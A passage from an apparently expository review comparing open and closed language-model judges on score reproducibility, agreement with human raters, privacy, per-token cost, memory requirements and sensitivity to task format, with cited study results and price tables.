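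### Fixed versions and repeatable scores

A downloaded judge stays the same, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a closed one. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded the version and date of every call to a closed judge and published the raw outputs, but they still warn that the scores may not be exactly reproducible. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), a study of judges that check whether two database records describe the same thing, made all the calls for each experiment in one continuous period to limit this risk. Dated versions, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues used, also help until the provider retires them.

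These precautions show that researchers take the problem seriously, but neither study measured how much a judge's scores change in practice.

An open judge can give the same answer different scores even when its weights don't change. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, ran two open judges on a local machine and had each rate 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. To reproduce every score, a researcher may also need the same sampling settings, software and hardware.

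Repeatable scores let other researchers check a study, but they are not evidence that the judge agrees with people. Llama, the more consistent judge, had a lower Pearson correlation with the average human rating than Qwen (0.28 compared with 0.34), and it overrated the answers by 23 points on average. The nine human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the judges' poor results.

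### Privacy and cost

A developer who runs an open judge on local machines doesn't have to send anyone the texts it rates. This matters when the texts contain medical records, customer messages or details of unreleased products. Laddha and colleagues list privacy among the reasons to use small judges, but they didn't measure it. The benefit depends on where the judge runs, so an open model on another company's servers offers no more privacy than a closed one, unless the contract says otherwise.

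Laddha and colleagues also give a simple formula for the cost of a closed judge:

$$C = N(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B)$$

Here $N$ is the number of judgments, $B_{\text{in}}$ and $B$ are the input and output tokens per judgment, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the prices per token. A judge that only writes a score has almost no output, so the input price dominates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists OpenAI's input prices for September 2026 at the discounted rate for requests sent in batches. At those prices, 100,000 judgments with prompts of 1,000 tokens would cost:

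| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Input cost of 100,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.00 | $100 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.50 | $250 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.00 | $500 |

Reasoning adds to these figures, since the user also pays for the reasoning tokens.

The cost of an open judge depends mostly on how busy its hardware is. For example, a hypothetical server that costs $10 an hour and can process 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour, would cost $0.28 per million tokens if it were always busy and $2.78 if it were busy a tenth of the time. Both figures are below the price of GPT-6 Astra and above that of GPT-4.1 mini, so open weights save money only compared with some closed judges.

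Larger judges also need more memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used two bytes per parameter, or 140 gigabytes for the weights alone, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. At the same precision, the weights of a 14-billion-parameter judge take 28 gigabytes and fit on one.

Local judges make the most sense for work that runs continuously. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe another model's activations in words and used the open Qwen3-32B to score the descriptions. In each round, they sampled eight descriptions per text and scored each on two questions, which would come to about 2.7 million judgments if the round used all 165,760 training texts. They used GPT-4.1 mini only for a separate set of case studies.

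### Small judges outside their usual format

Small judges are more sensitive to the format of the task. Across the twelve set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried with each judge on MT-Bench, accuracy ranged as follows:

| Judge | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 33.4% | 81.6% |

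Prometheus, the only specialised judge of the four, varied the most across formats. A developer who picked the wrong format could have lost up to 48 points with Prometheus, compared with at most 7 with GPT-4o.

A judge's rank can also change with the task. Among the 16 small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, Phi-4 was the best at deciding whether a solution was correct but ranked ninth at rating MT-Bench conversations. For some families of models, accuracy was nearly 40 points lower on general questions than in mathematics. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation doesn't require large closed models, but they tested no closed judges, so their results can't show how much a developer would lose by not using one.

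Training can also improve one kind of rating at the expense of another. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study of health advice, fine-tuning followed by training on preferences raised three open judges' average correlation with people from 0.08 to 0.13, but the correlation for the advice's completeness fell from 0.13 to 0.08. Developers who train a judge therefore need labelled examples for every quality the judge will rate, in the format it will use.
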